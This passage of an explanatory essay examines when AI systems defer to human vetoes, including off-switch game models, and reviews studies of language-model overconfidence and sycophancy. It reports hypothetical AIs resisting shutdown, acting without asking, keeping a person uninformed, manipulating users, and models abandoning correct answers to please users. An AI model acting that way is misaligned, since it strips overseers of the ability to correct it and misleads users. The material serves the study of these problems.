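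*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, illustrates the problem using an AI that has three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When the AI starts making blue paperclips, a programmer shouts and runs for the off switch, so the AI rules out the first theory. If it could learn nothing more, any mix of red paperclips and yellow staples would achieve 50% of the best possible result on average. It should accept shutdown if people would achieve more than 50% without it. With 100 equally likely theories left, they would need to achieve just over 1%.

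But the AI can also stay on, find out which theory is right and act on it. If people would achieve, say, 70% on their own, its options compare as follows.

| AI's option | Expected share of the best result |
|---|---|
| Make red paperclips, yellow staples or some of each | 50% |
| Accept shutdown and leave the decision to people | 70% |
| Resist shutdown, learn the answer, then act on it | 100% |

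The AI here knows that it lacks the answer and could get it, so it is never overconfident. Yudkowsky points out that an AI will stop exploring once it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can foresee this and protect itself in advance. A contributor to the forum discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* rejects the wider argument but concedes that uncertainty about a person's utility matters only while there is still something to learn about it.

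The hotel example shows the same incentive on a smaller scale. If Rob believes the original range of −40 to 60 and Alice errs 10% of the time, asking her is worth 15.4. If he could learn the booking's exact value from her old hotel reviews, reading them and deciding alone would be worth 18.

A designer might try to prevent this by making Alice's veto Rob's only evidence of what she wants, but this is hard to arrange. Her veto is informative only if her preferences affect what she does, and in that case her other behaviour is probably informative too. The main exception is a choice so unfamiliar that she has no view until she sees the proposal.

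### Does an AI that has learned correctly need correcting?

One reply is that a good assistant should behave this way. If Rob has correctly learned which hotels Alice likes, her veto can only introduce mistakes. Russell objects that the paperclip example works only because the AI began by ruling out everything people really want. He adds that if the AI's final estimate were slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they would probably be far better off than if they had relied on their own efforts.

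Russell also points out that "keep observing" is an action the AI can propose in the off-switch game. If it isn't sure that people would allow this, it should ask, and if observing is certain to be harmless, there is no problem. This is a good answer if people don't err, but if they do, the AI may observe without permission because it calculates that they are too likely to refuse by mistake.

Yudkowsky agrees that an AI with a perfect rule for learning human values would be safe to leave in charge. But he thinks any rule we currently know how to state would produce an estimate so far from those values that an AI maximising it would destroy everything people care about, and that the AI wouldn't let anyone correct the rule. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a narrower objection: the reply makes safety depend entirely on a learning procedure that must give the right answer given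 unlimited evidence. Many researchers wanted corrigibility because they doubted they could find such a procedure.

Christiano's objection seems right. The assistant that didn't track ripeness would have kept overruling the shop owner however many orders it saw. Russell's figure of 99.9% also assumes that a small error in the AI's model leads to a small loss for people. Hong and Bhatia disagree with Skalse and Abate about when small modelling errors have small effects.

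The problem may be less urgent if AIs are still far from having learned all they can. Until they have, an uncertain AI has some reason to listen to people, and researchers can inspect what it has learned before giving it more power. An AI may also know what a person wants but doubt its ability to achieve that. *The Veto Variable* therefore counts an agent's goal as settled only if the agent sees no value in having people correct its mistakes in pursuing it. For example, an assistant that knows the shop owner wants profit could still want her to catch its arithmetic errors.

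But the same paper argues that even a correct goal may not protect people's control. An AI that cares about human welfare has a strong reason not to harm people, but it can still, without harming anyone, make them less likely to use a veto.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

An AI may also bypass a person because she lacks information that it has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues model an AI and a person who have different information but want the same outcome. The AI can ask her without penalty, and she reasons correctly from what she knows.

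In their first example, an AI helps a person delete files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the AI has either legacy or modern code for the job. All four combinations are equally likely. She knows only the version, and the AI knows only the type of code. Not running the code is worth zero, and running it has the following values.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
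| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person has to answer without knowing which code the AI has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she approves. The average result is 1.

They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks her only about modern code. She gives the same answers as before, but legacy code now also runs on version 1.0, and the average result rises to 1.75. No other arrangement does as well. If the AI made every decision alone, for example, the average would be 0.5.

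The AI knows that legacy code has only a 50% chance of working. It runs the code without asking the human because she would give the wrong answer, refusing the legacy version that works and approving the one that fails. Her answers suit modern code, and because the AI asks only about modern code, she can infer from a request that the code is modern.

Garber and colleagues prove that such cases can't arise when one side knows everything the other knows. If the person knows everything the AI knows about the situation, as in the original off-switch game, the AI can always defer, even if neither knows the whole truth. If the AI knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer.

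### More information, less deference

A second example shows that an AI doesn't always defer more as the person learns more, although the previous two results suggest it would. In this example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
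| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, she refuses when the version is 1.0 or 1.1 and approves when it is 2.0. The AI asks about both types, and the average result is 1.

If she can see the full number, the best plan is for her to approve on 1.1 as well, so that type B can run there. But she would then refuse type A on 1.0, where it helps, and approve it on 1.1, where it does harm. The AI therefore runs type A without asking and asks only about type B. The average result rises to 1.33, compared with at most 1.17 if the AI had to ask every time.

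Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less. In another example, an AI can fix bugs for a programmer but may introduce new ones. If it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks the programmer first unless there are many. If it can tell only whether there are more than a few, it asks only when there are few.

Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the AI observes one of three things, one of them far more common than the other two. If it can't send any messages, it always asks. If it can choose between two messages, it uses them to tell the person which of the two rare observations it has made, and it acts alone on the common one. It then asks only rarely. With three messages it can report exactly what it has observed, and it always asks again. (In the preprint's example, an AI with two messages would do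 equally well by always asking and using one message for two of the observations. Increasing one payoff by half breaks the tie, so the general claim still holds.)

In these examples, the person treats the AI's request as a clue to what it knows. But similar effects arise if she ignores the clue and decides only from her own information. In that case, telling her more can make the outcome worse, so even an AI that shares her goals could have a reason to keep her uninformed.

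Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. An AI that could tell the person everything it knew could always defer to her. A language model can write a very long report, but she has limited time to read it, so communication will probably stay limited for complex decisions.

### Why an AI might refuse to listen

An AI may also not want to know what the person thinks. Besides the example of misleading answers, Neth offers a second argument against guaranteed deference, which concerns the theorem about the value of free information. I. J. Good's version is

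$$\sum_E p(E)\,\max_f \mathbb{E}[f\mid E]\;\ge\;\max_f \mathbb{E}[f]$$

The right side is the value of the best action f now. The left side is the average value of the best action after learning which E is true. The theorem assumes that the AI maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth argues that real AIs may not meet either condition, and an AI can fail to meet them without being overconfident.

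Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do. An AI that follows one may avoid evidence because the evidence could mislead it. In an extreme case, a shop's AI assistant considers only the worst outcome of each option. It can order a $100 repair for a freezer, and the shop will lose $5,000 of stock if the freezer fails. If the assistant asks the owner first, she might wrongly refuse, so the worst outcome of asking is losing $5,000. The worst outcome of ordering the repair is losing $100, so the assistant orders it without asking.

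An AI might also have imprecise beliefs, meaning that it holds a range of probabilities when it lacks the information to choose one. Suppose an AI called Rob thinks there is exactly a 50% chance that Alice would like a hotel. She would gain 30 if she liked it and lose 20 if she didn't, so booking it is worth 5 on average. Rob could ask her first, but it has little idea how reliable her answer would be, and puts the chance that she is right anywhere between 10% and 90%. Whichever answer she gave, the chance that she would like the hotel could then also be anywhere between 10% and 90%. If Rob judges each option by the least favourable probability, it would value booking at −15 after hearing her answer, and would do nothing. Rob can foresee this, so it prefers to book without asking her.

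Neth's other case is an AI that doubts that it will update correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is intractable in general, so a real AI could at best approximate it, and an advanced AI would probably know this. The confident Rob, who had little to gain from asking Alice, would prefer not to hear her answer if it thought there was even a 2% chance of reacting to her answer the wrong way round.

These arguments are weaker if Alice makes no errors and Rob must follow her answer. Asking her is then at least as good as Rob's other options in every case, so neither worst-case reasoning nor imprecise beliefs give Rob a reason to avoid it. An AI that doubts it would update its beliefs correctly would only have to obey her answer. Neth's argument therefore matters mainly when Alice might mislead Rob, or when Rob can decide for itself after hearing her answer.

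Neth concludes that it is possible to prove that AIs will defer under strong assumptions, but these may not hold for real AIs. Weaker assumptions cover more AIs but prove little.

### What a proof requires

Carey and Everitt provide an example of how strong the assumptions may need to be. They call an AI "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever stopping would be better for the person than continuing, judged by the information she has when she decides whether to ask for shutdown. The AI doesn't have to wait for her to ask. They prove that an AI in an assistance game is shutdown aligned if four conditions hold:

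1. The AI can infer the person's values with certainty from what it observes.
2. The AI controls whether it shuts down.
3. The person never asks for shutdown when continuing would be better.
4. Apart from her values, the AI observes everything that she observes before deciding whether to ask.

The first condition requires the AI to have finished learning the person's values and to have learned them correctly, which Yudkowsky doubts we can achieve. The third excludes people who sometimes veto good actions, such as the cautious Alice. The fourth fails in the file-deletion game, where only the person knows the version. Calibration doesn't guarantee any of the four. For example, a perfectly calibrated AI can be only 70% sure of a person's values, which doesn't meet the first condition.

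A shutdown-aligned AI may also disobey a request to shut down. Carey and Everitt prove that it will obey the requests it receives if it meets further conditions, including uncertainty about the person's values. But the first proof requires the AI to know those values for certain, so no AI can meet the conditions of both proofs.

In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she tells it. It is still shutdown aligned, because it has worked out what she really wants and shuts down whenever it should. If she came to care only about whether it obeyed her, her utility from this chatbot would be −1, compared with 0 from shutting it down.

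In a related example, an AI distorts a person's report of her preferences and then decodes it. If the AI is wrong about how the distortion works, she gets −2/3 on average, while an AI that followed her report without manipulating her would have given her 2/3. A well-calibrated AI would have less reason to manipulate her, because it would know it might be wrong about the distortion.

### What calibration would cure

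Calibration is most useful if it holds in the cases where the AI would overrule someone. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. A person objects to 80 of the 100 bad decisions and 40 of the 900 good ones, so the AI is right in only a third of the 120 cases where she objects. If it is still 90% confident after hearing her objections, it is badly overconfident in these cases, even though its overall record is perfectly calibrated.

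An AI that was calibrated in these cases too, and about the person as well as itself, would avoid some failures but not others.

| Why the AI doesn't defer | Would calibration cure it? |
|---|---|
| It thinks its estimates are more exact than they are | Yes |
| It overestimates how often the person errs | Yes |
| Its model leaves out something she cares about | Only if it gives enough weight to the chance that its model is wrong |
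| It doubts its own updating | Only if the doubt is exaggerated |
| She really does err too often | No |
| It has learned all it can from her | No |
| It has information that she lacks | No |
| It gives extra weight to worst cases or has imprecise beliefs | No |

If the AI maximises expected utility and its beliefs are accurate, it bypasses the person only when this improves her results on average. Bypassing her may still be unacceptable for an irreversible decision. Neth points out that a single failure to defer could be catastrophic, even if an AI deferred in almost every other case.

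To make an AI defer in such cases, designers would need to give it a reason that doesn't depend on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes this approach and proves that an AI will be corrigible in a version of Garber and colleagues' game if it ranks deference above its task. Such a ranking can make outcomes worse. In the file-deletion game, a person who insisted on making every decision would get an average payoff of 1 instead of 1.75. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how much she values control and on whether the payoffs include everything she cares about.

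## How overconfident are current language models?

Better calibration would help only to the extent that AIs are miscalibrated now. Language models usually overestimate their chances of success, sometimes by more than 50 percentage points, and they overestimate most on hard tasks. But some models underestimate their chances, and the result can depend on how researchers measure confidence.

### Four ways to measure confidence

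A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers can use these probabilities to measure its confidence. For questions with a fixed set of answers, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide the probability c of the model's answer y by the total for all the permitted answers:

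$$\hat c(y)=\frac{c(y)}{\sum_{y'}c(y')}$$

If a model answering a multiple-choice question gives B a probability of 0.45 and the other options a combined 0.15, its confidence in B is 0.45/0.60, or 75%. An open-ended question has too many possible answers for this calculation, so Xie and colleagues let the model answer, ask it whether the answer is correct, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

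The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage, which works even if its developer doesn't reveal token probabilities. Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. If it answers B in eight of ten tries, its confidence in B is 80%. Another method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right. A successful probe shows that the model contains information about its own accuracy, but not that the model uses it.

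These methods can disagree because they measure different things. Token probabilities show how likely the model is to write an answer, not how likely the answer is to be right. A model that has just written "the answer should be C" will almost certainly write C next, however weak its reasoning was. Michael and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to compare token probabilities with stated confidence. Agreement between samples measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time looks certain. Stated percentages partly reflect human habits such as rounding. On one test, 91% of the estimates from chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities.

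Different measures of a model's confidence can disagree widely. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), small models answered questions with ten options each. Their stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher than their token probabilities and 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy. A model's wording can also suggest less confidence than the consistency of its answers does. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a model that consistently gave the right answer to a question about how to make oneself sneeze, but hedged it with phrases such as "I think".

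Most of the studies below use stated percentages, so they may not capture the estimates that guide a model's choices.

### From pretraining to later training

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the neural networks of the time were overconfident. But in 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large language models that had only been pretrained to predict text were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Developers then began to train models further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people rate highly. Xie and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that this training makes models systematically overconfident, and *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites later evidence that it also distorts the models' internal probabilities.

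### Agents that predict their own success

Confidence matters more when a model carries out a long task alone than when it answers a quiz question. Kaddour and colleagues gave coding agents 100 software tasks, most of which required changes to several files. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not the test results.

| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
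|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work starts | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work, when asked if it is correct | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, when asked to find bugs first | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Gemini predicted beforehand that it would almost certainly succeed, but it failed nearly 80% of the time. If it used that prediction to decide who should do a task, it would do the task itself instead of giving it to an engineer who would succeed 90% of the time.

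Agents were less overconfident when they looked for bugs, and these adversarial estimates were the best calibrated of those made before or after the work. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the search lowered confidence by about the same amount whether the work was good or bad, so its estimates moved closer to the truth on average but did not separate good work from bad any better. The other two models lost more confidence in bad work than in good, but with only 100 tasks, that difference could be due to chance.

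The low estimates made partway through a run have the same weakness. Claude became underconfident, but it doubted the runs that succeeded nearly as much as the runs that failed. Kaddour and colleagues measure how well estimates separate successes from failures using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5, and no single kind of estimate scored above 0.64 for any of the three models. Agents with such estimates couldn't reliably pick out the tasks to hand to a person, even if their confidence were right on average.

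More information doesn't necessarily improve a model's estimates. Estimates made before the work separated success from failure slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished work, though again the difference could be chance. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, proposed small experiments based on a recent paper and forecast which would reach a threshold they had set. Their forecasts beat a simple base rate but were not measurably more accurate than those from a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the experiment descriptions.

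In *Blind Spots* (2026), Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary tested three models on tasks done by typing commands into a computer terminal, such as configuring a system. Each model estimated its chance of success before starting. GLM-5.2, a large model, was overconfident by 13 points, and two small models were overconfident by 22 and 38 points. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points.

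The small models were more overconfident mainly because they failed more often. On the easier tasks, all three predicted success rates between about 77% and 86%, but their actual rates ranged from 42% to 73%. On one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B failed every time.

The gap was bigger in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers removed problems that were unclear or that someone had already solved, which left 87. The model had given itself an average chance of 62% on these, and it solved nine,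 or 10%.

Solving nine open problems in three weeks is a considerable achievement, and the model's estimates were still useful for ranking the problems (AUROC 0.71). The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore use the ratings to decide which problems the model should try first, but not to predict whether it would succeed.

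Part of the gap probably comes from letting the model choose the problems. If its estimates contain random errors, the problems it rates above 50% will include many that it is less likely to solve than it estimated. An AI that keeps the decisions it is most confident about and hands over the rest would be selecting in the same way, so it could be more overconfident about the decisions it keeps than about decisions in general.

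In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents built models to forecast financial returns and estimated the chance that each would beat a simple benchmark. The table covers only the cases where the agents reached a positive conclusion.

| Agent | Average stated chance | How often the forecasting model beat the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 59% | 41% |
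| Sol | 69% | 48% |
| Terra | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 8% |

Someone who already knew an agent's conclusion would have learned almost nothing more from its stated probability.

Agents can also expect too much from work that has passed their own checks. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, agents can test their work on some visible cases before it is scored on hidden ones. They predicted higher hidden scores than they got. When the hidden cases were designed to differ from the visible ones, the agents predicted only 27% of the drop in their scores.

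### Compared with people

People are overconfident too, but less so than the five models tested in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025). Sun, Li and colleagues gave yes-or-no questions to the models and to people recruited online, generating the questions automatically so that the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The people were right 66% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, and their average confidence was 70%, so they were overconfident by 4 points. The models were overconfident by between 20 points (OpenAI's o1) and 60 points (GPT-3.5).

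People and models differed most in calibration on questions they were less sure about. When people were 100% sure, they were right 81% of the time, which made them about as overconfident as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 at that level. But people became better calibrated as their confidence fell, and when they put their chances at 50%, they were right 54% of the time. For GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell by about 25 points for every 10-point fall in confidence. A model that was right 80% of the time when it claimed 100% confidence would be right only about 55% of the time when it claimed 90%. This overconfidence is a serious problem for deference, because an AI has the most to gain from asking a person when its own answer is doubtful.

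Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a Carnegie Mellon University study in which researchers asked people and four chatbots to predict their scores on trivia questions, forecasts of football games and the Academy Awards, and a game of identifying hand-drawn sketches. Both groups tended to predict scores that were too high. When asked afterwards how well they had done, people lowered their estimates. Someone who expected 18 right answers and got 15 would typically guess 16. The chatbots did not lower theirs, and tended to become even more overconfident. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had got about 14 right.

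An overprecise AI could in principle learn from bad results, as the hotel assistant Rob could when bookings turned out better or worse than he had thought possible. But it would have to recognise that those results were bad, which these chatbots apparently failed to do.

The Carnegie Mellon results varied with the task and the model. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024), a poster on the earlier experiments, reports that ChatGPT was well calibrated about football games, while people were slightly underconfident.

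More recent models can match a person's Brier score. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, compared with 0.105 for a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the score they would have got by guessing at random and claiming 25% confidence. Because there was only one volunteer, the results are better evidence of how much the models differ from each other than of how they compare with people.

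### When models are underconfident

Michael and colleagues found that 11 models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles but underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers asked each model to guess the age at which a person would die and to estimate the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For guesses that had to be within one year, the models estimated a 34% chance of being right, when the true chance was 10%. For guesses that could be off by 20 years, they estimated 81%, when the true chance was 92%.

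The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much less overconfident on this test than the chat models. Their average confidence was 53.5%, almost the same as their average score of 54.2%. The chat models' average confidence was 66.5%, and their average score was 52.8%.

Task difficulty may also explain some differences between newer models. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had agents rebuild programs without seeing the source code and then estimate their own scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated, with estimates in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score by more than 10 points. But Opus 5 scored 96.8% on average, compared with 82% for Sol, and a model that scores nearly 100% has little room to overestimate.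 On one program where both models did badly, each estimated about 70%, but they scored 7% and 14.5%.

Even models with similar accuracy can differ in how overconfident they are. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models to answer questions from financial documents. When the evidence was mixed in with irrelevant files, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both answered about 78% of the questions correctly. On answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, Sol was overconfident by 17 points and Fable 5 by about 5. The automatic grader marked some right answers wrong, so the true gaps may be smaller.

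ffrench-Constant and colleagues also found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four of their types of question. One type was meant to be unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The better models sensibly claimed 25%, the rate for random guessing among four options, but were right more often than that.

In *NIBench* (2026), a brain-imaging benchmark, GPT-6 Astra leaned towards underconfidence and Claude Opus 5.5 towards overconfidence, the reverse of what the results above might suggest about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The two models judged scientific claims from data with the same accuracy, but GPT-6 Astra was too cautious in 22 judgments and too certain in only seven. For example, GPT-6 Astra called one claim undetermined although its own analysis supported the claim, and Opus 5.5 accepted another although its own range of likely effects included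 zero.

How well a stated percentage predicts whether an answer is right varies just as widely. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models guessed authors' ages, and for five of them, higher confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or went with lower accuracy. By contrast, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that Claude Fable 5.2's confidence was informative when it tried to name a text's author. When it stated at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time.

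### Why are models overconfident?

One explanation is that developers reward models for right answers without penalising false confidence. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model gets the highest expected score by always guessing. Claiming to be certain doesn't lower its score either.

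There is good experimental evidence that rewarding models only for correctness can make them overconfident. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained three small models with different rewards. Those rewarded only for correctness became the most overconfident, while those whose reward included a version of the Brier score were well calibrated. Because the experiment changed the reward directly, it is better evidence of a cause than a comparison between finished models, although larger models might respond differently.

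Xie and colleagues offer a related explanation for overconfident token probabilities. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 60% of questions of some kind, and nothing in a question indicates whether it is one of them. A model trained to predict text does best by giving "yes" a probability of 60%. But if a model is rewarded for each right answer, its best strategy is to always answer "yes", which gets 60% right, whereas answering "yes" 60% of the time gets only 52% right (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Reward training therefore pushes the probability of "yes" towards 100%, even though "yes" is still right only 60% of the time.

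Qwen3-4B, a small model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, had an average calibration error of 0.163. Further training to predict correct answers cut this to 0.034, while further training on rewards or preferences made its confidence less reliable. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that, during a common type of reinforcement learning, models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well even as accuracy improved. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that a model trained by the same method also stated confidence percentages that were far too high.

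This explanation must be incomplete, because developers typically train reasoning models with a great deal of reinforcement learning, yet Michael and colleagues found them better calibrated than chat models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5 had a worse Brier score at its lowest reasoning setting than at the higher ones. Reasoning may help a model identify what could go wrong, and this benefit may outweigh the harm from reinforcement learning. Michael and colleagues compare it to having people think about why they might be wrong, which reduces their overconfidence.

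They also suggest, without testing it, that people may prefer confident answers, in which case training on human ratings would reward a confident tone. If so, some overconfidence is a side effect of seeking approval, much as people in the persuasion experiments became overconfident when they had to convince others.

Producing an answer, or seeing a plausible one, may also raise a model's confidence. Xu and colleagues significantly reduced overconfidence by asking models how confident they were about a question before asking for the answer in a separate step. Several mathematical failures in Khaitan and colleagues' study fit this explanation. The model often reduced a conjecture to a simpler problem and treated that as nearly a proof. It gave itself a 90% chance of success on one problem, but its approach depended on inequalities it couldn't prove.

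Models might instead have learned overconfidence from human writing. Sun and colleagues started from this idea, but the people in their experiment were much better calibrated than the models, so imitation alone can't explain the gap. They propose that models lack a sense of what they don't know. Someone who recognises a Roman emperor's name in a question may also realise that she knows little Roman history, but they argue that a model can't tell that its training data left out other Roman figures. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

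Some overconfidence needs no special cause. Michael and colleagues point out that if confidence only roughly tracks accuracy, it will change less than accuracy does as tasks get harder. A model that always claims about 80% confidence will be overconfident on tasks where it succeeds 40% of the time and underconfident on tasks where it succeeds 95% of the time. This fits the results on the terminal tasks, where models with very different success rates made similar predictions. A model can therefore become less overconfident on a benchmark just by getting better at the tasks, then become overconfident again when people give it harder ones.

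## Do overconfident language models defer less to people?

If overconfidence makes an AI seek influence, more confident language models should defer to people less often. In experiments, models are less likely to change an answer when they are more confident in it. But they often give little weight to how reliable the other party is, and many have learned in training to give in when a user objects, even when they were confident in the answer.

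A complete test would raise a model's confidence without changing its accuracy, then measure how often it overrides, persuades or bypasses a real person. The experiments below each cover part of this test, mostly using quiz questions and advice the researchers made up.

### How models respond to contrary advice

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave each model advice from a fictional language model, which they described as 50% to 100% accurate and could make agree or disagree with the first answer. They showed the model its own first answer in some trials and hid it in others.

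The researchers studied Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, in most detail. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if it couldn't see its first answer, but only 39% of the time if it could. Seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points without giving it any new information about the city. This comes close to the test described above, because Gemma became more confident without a reason to and then deferred less. Gemma wasn't just copying the displayed answer. On an easy task, it changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced its first answer with a wrong one, compared with 8.8% when the answer was its own.

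Gemma also gave contrary advice too much weight. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.9\times0.3}{0.9\times0.3+0.1\times0.7}\approx 79\%$$

so it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time in such cases unless it had been at least 96% confident. Even an adviser with an accuracy of 50%, no better than a coin, was enough to make it switch more than half the time if its confidence was below 77%, although some of those changes were probably random. On average, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify, while supporting advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far.

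After contrary advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was 30 points too low when that answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. The visible case is closer to an ordinary conversation, in which a model can see what it has already said. In that case, the model's bias toward its own answer outweighs its tendency to overreact to contrary advice, which leaves it somewhat overconfident. GPT-4o showed both biases too. But the advice supposedly came from another model, so the experiment doesn't establish how these models would respond to a person.

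### Giving way to users

Experiments on sycophancy come closer to that question. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to give responses that match a user's beliefs, often at the expense of truth. It also cites earlier work in which models moved further towards users' beliefs than Bayesian inference would justify. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes a well-known experiment on ten older models, in which asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average.

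The same training can produce both overconfidence and sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with later versions of the same models. They measured how strongly a model prefers its own answer to an alternative (the lead) and how far a user's suggestion moves it towards that alternative (the push). The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

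A model's lead for its preferred answer and the push from a suggestion are both measured in log-odds. With two options, a model that is 88% sure has a lead of 2, and one that is 99.75% sure has a lead of 6. A suggestion with a push of 3 would change the first model's answer but not the second's, even though both gave it the same weight. Later training increased the typical lead by a factor of two to twenty, while accuracy usually changed by only a few points. The released models therefore changed their answers less often when a suggestion came before the question, as the overconfidence argument predicts. A larger lead makes a model less likely to give up its wrong answers, as well as its right ones, in response to a suggestion.

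The released models deferred to the user much more when the user disagreed after they had answered. When the user wrote "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option, the models that had gone through later training gave up between 61% and 100% of their correct answers. They had followed the same sentence only 12% to 52% of the time when it came before the question. In three of the five model families that Yao and colleagues compared, these models gave up all or nearly all of even their firmest answers, and in a fourth they gave up between a third and three-quarters of them. In the fifth, Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up nearly all of its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its firmest ones.

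Even when users wrote only that they didn't think the answer was right, without suggesting another, the released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they were least sure of and between 6% and 52% of the ones they were surest of. The base models mostly kept their answers.

Training on human approval alone can't explain the habit. In one model family, it was already present after the model had learned to imitate example responses, and training on preferences then reduced it. In another, it grew at every stage of training. Training a model to be sycophantic also doesn't necessarily change its confidence much. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), such training raised the average calibration error by only 0.006, a difference that could be due to chance.

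These models give way to users without judging that the users know better. If they were comparing the user's judgment with their own, they would give way less often on answers they were surer of, but several gave way almost as often on those. They also give way only when the user has a chance to object. An AI shop assistant that gives in whenever the owner complains can still place an order before she hears about it. Its sycophancy then doesn't protect her veto, and its overconfidence may give it a reason not to ask her first.

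The models that Yao and colleagues tested in conversation were small and are now fairly old, and they answered with a single letter without reasoning first. Larger models that reason may behave differently. Still, the results show that a model can be very firm in its answers and yield to users anyway, so we can't tell whether a model is overconfident just from how often it yields.

### Whose judgment counts

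The comparison in the off-switch game also requires the AI to estimate how reliable the person is. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested whether the source of advice affects models' answers. Four models answered yes-or-no questions after reading that up to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. The advice from each source was right half the time.

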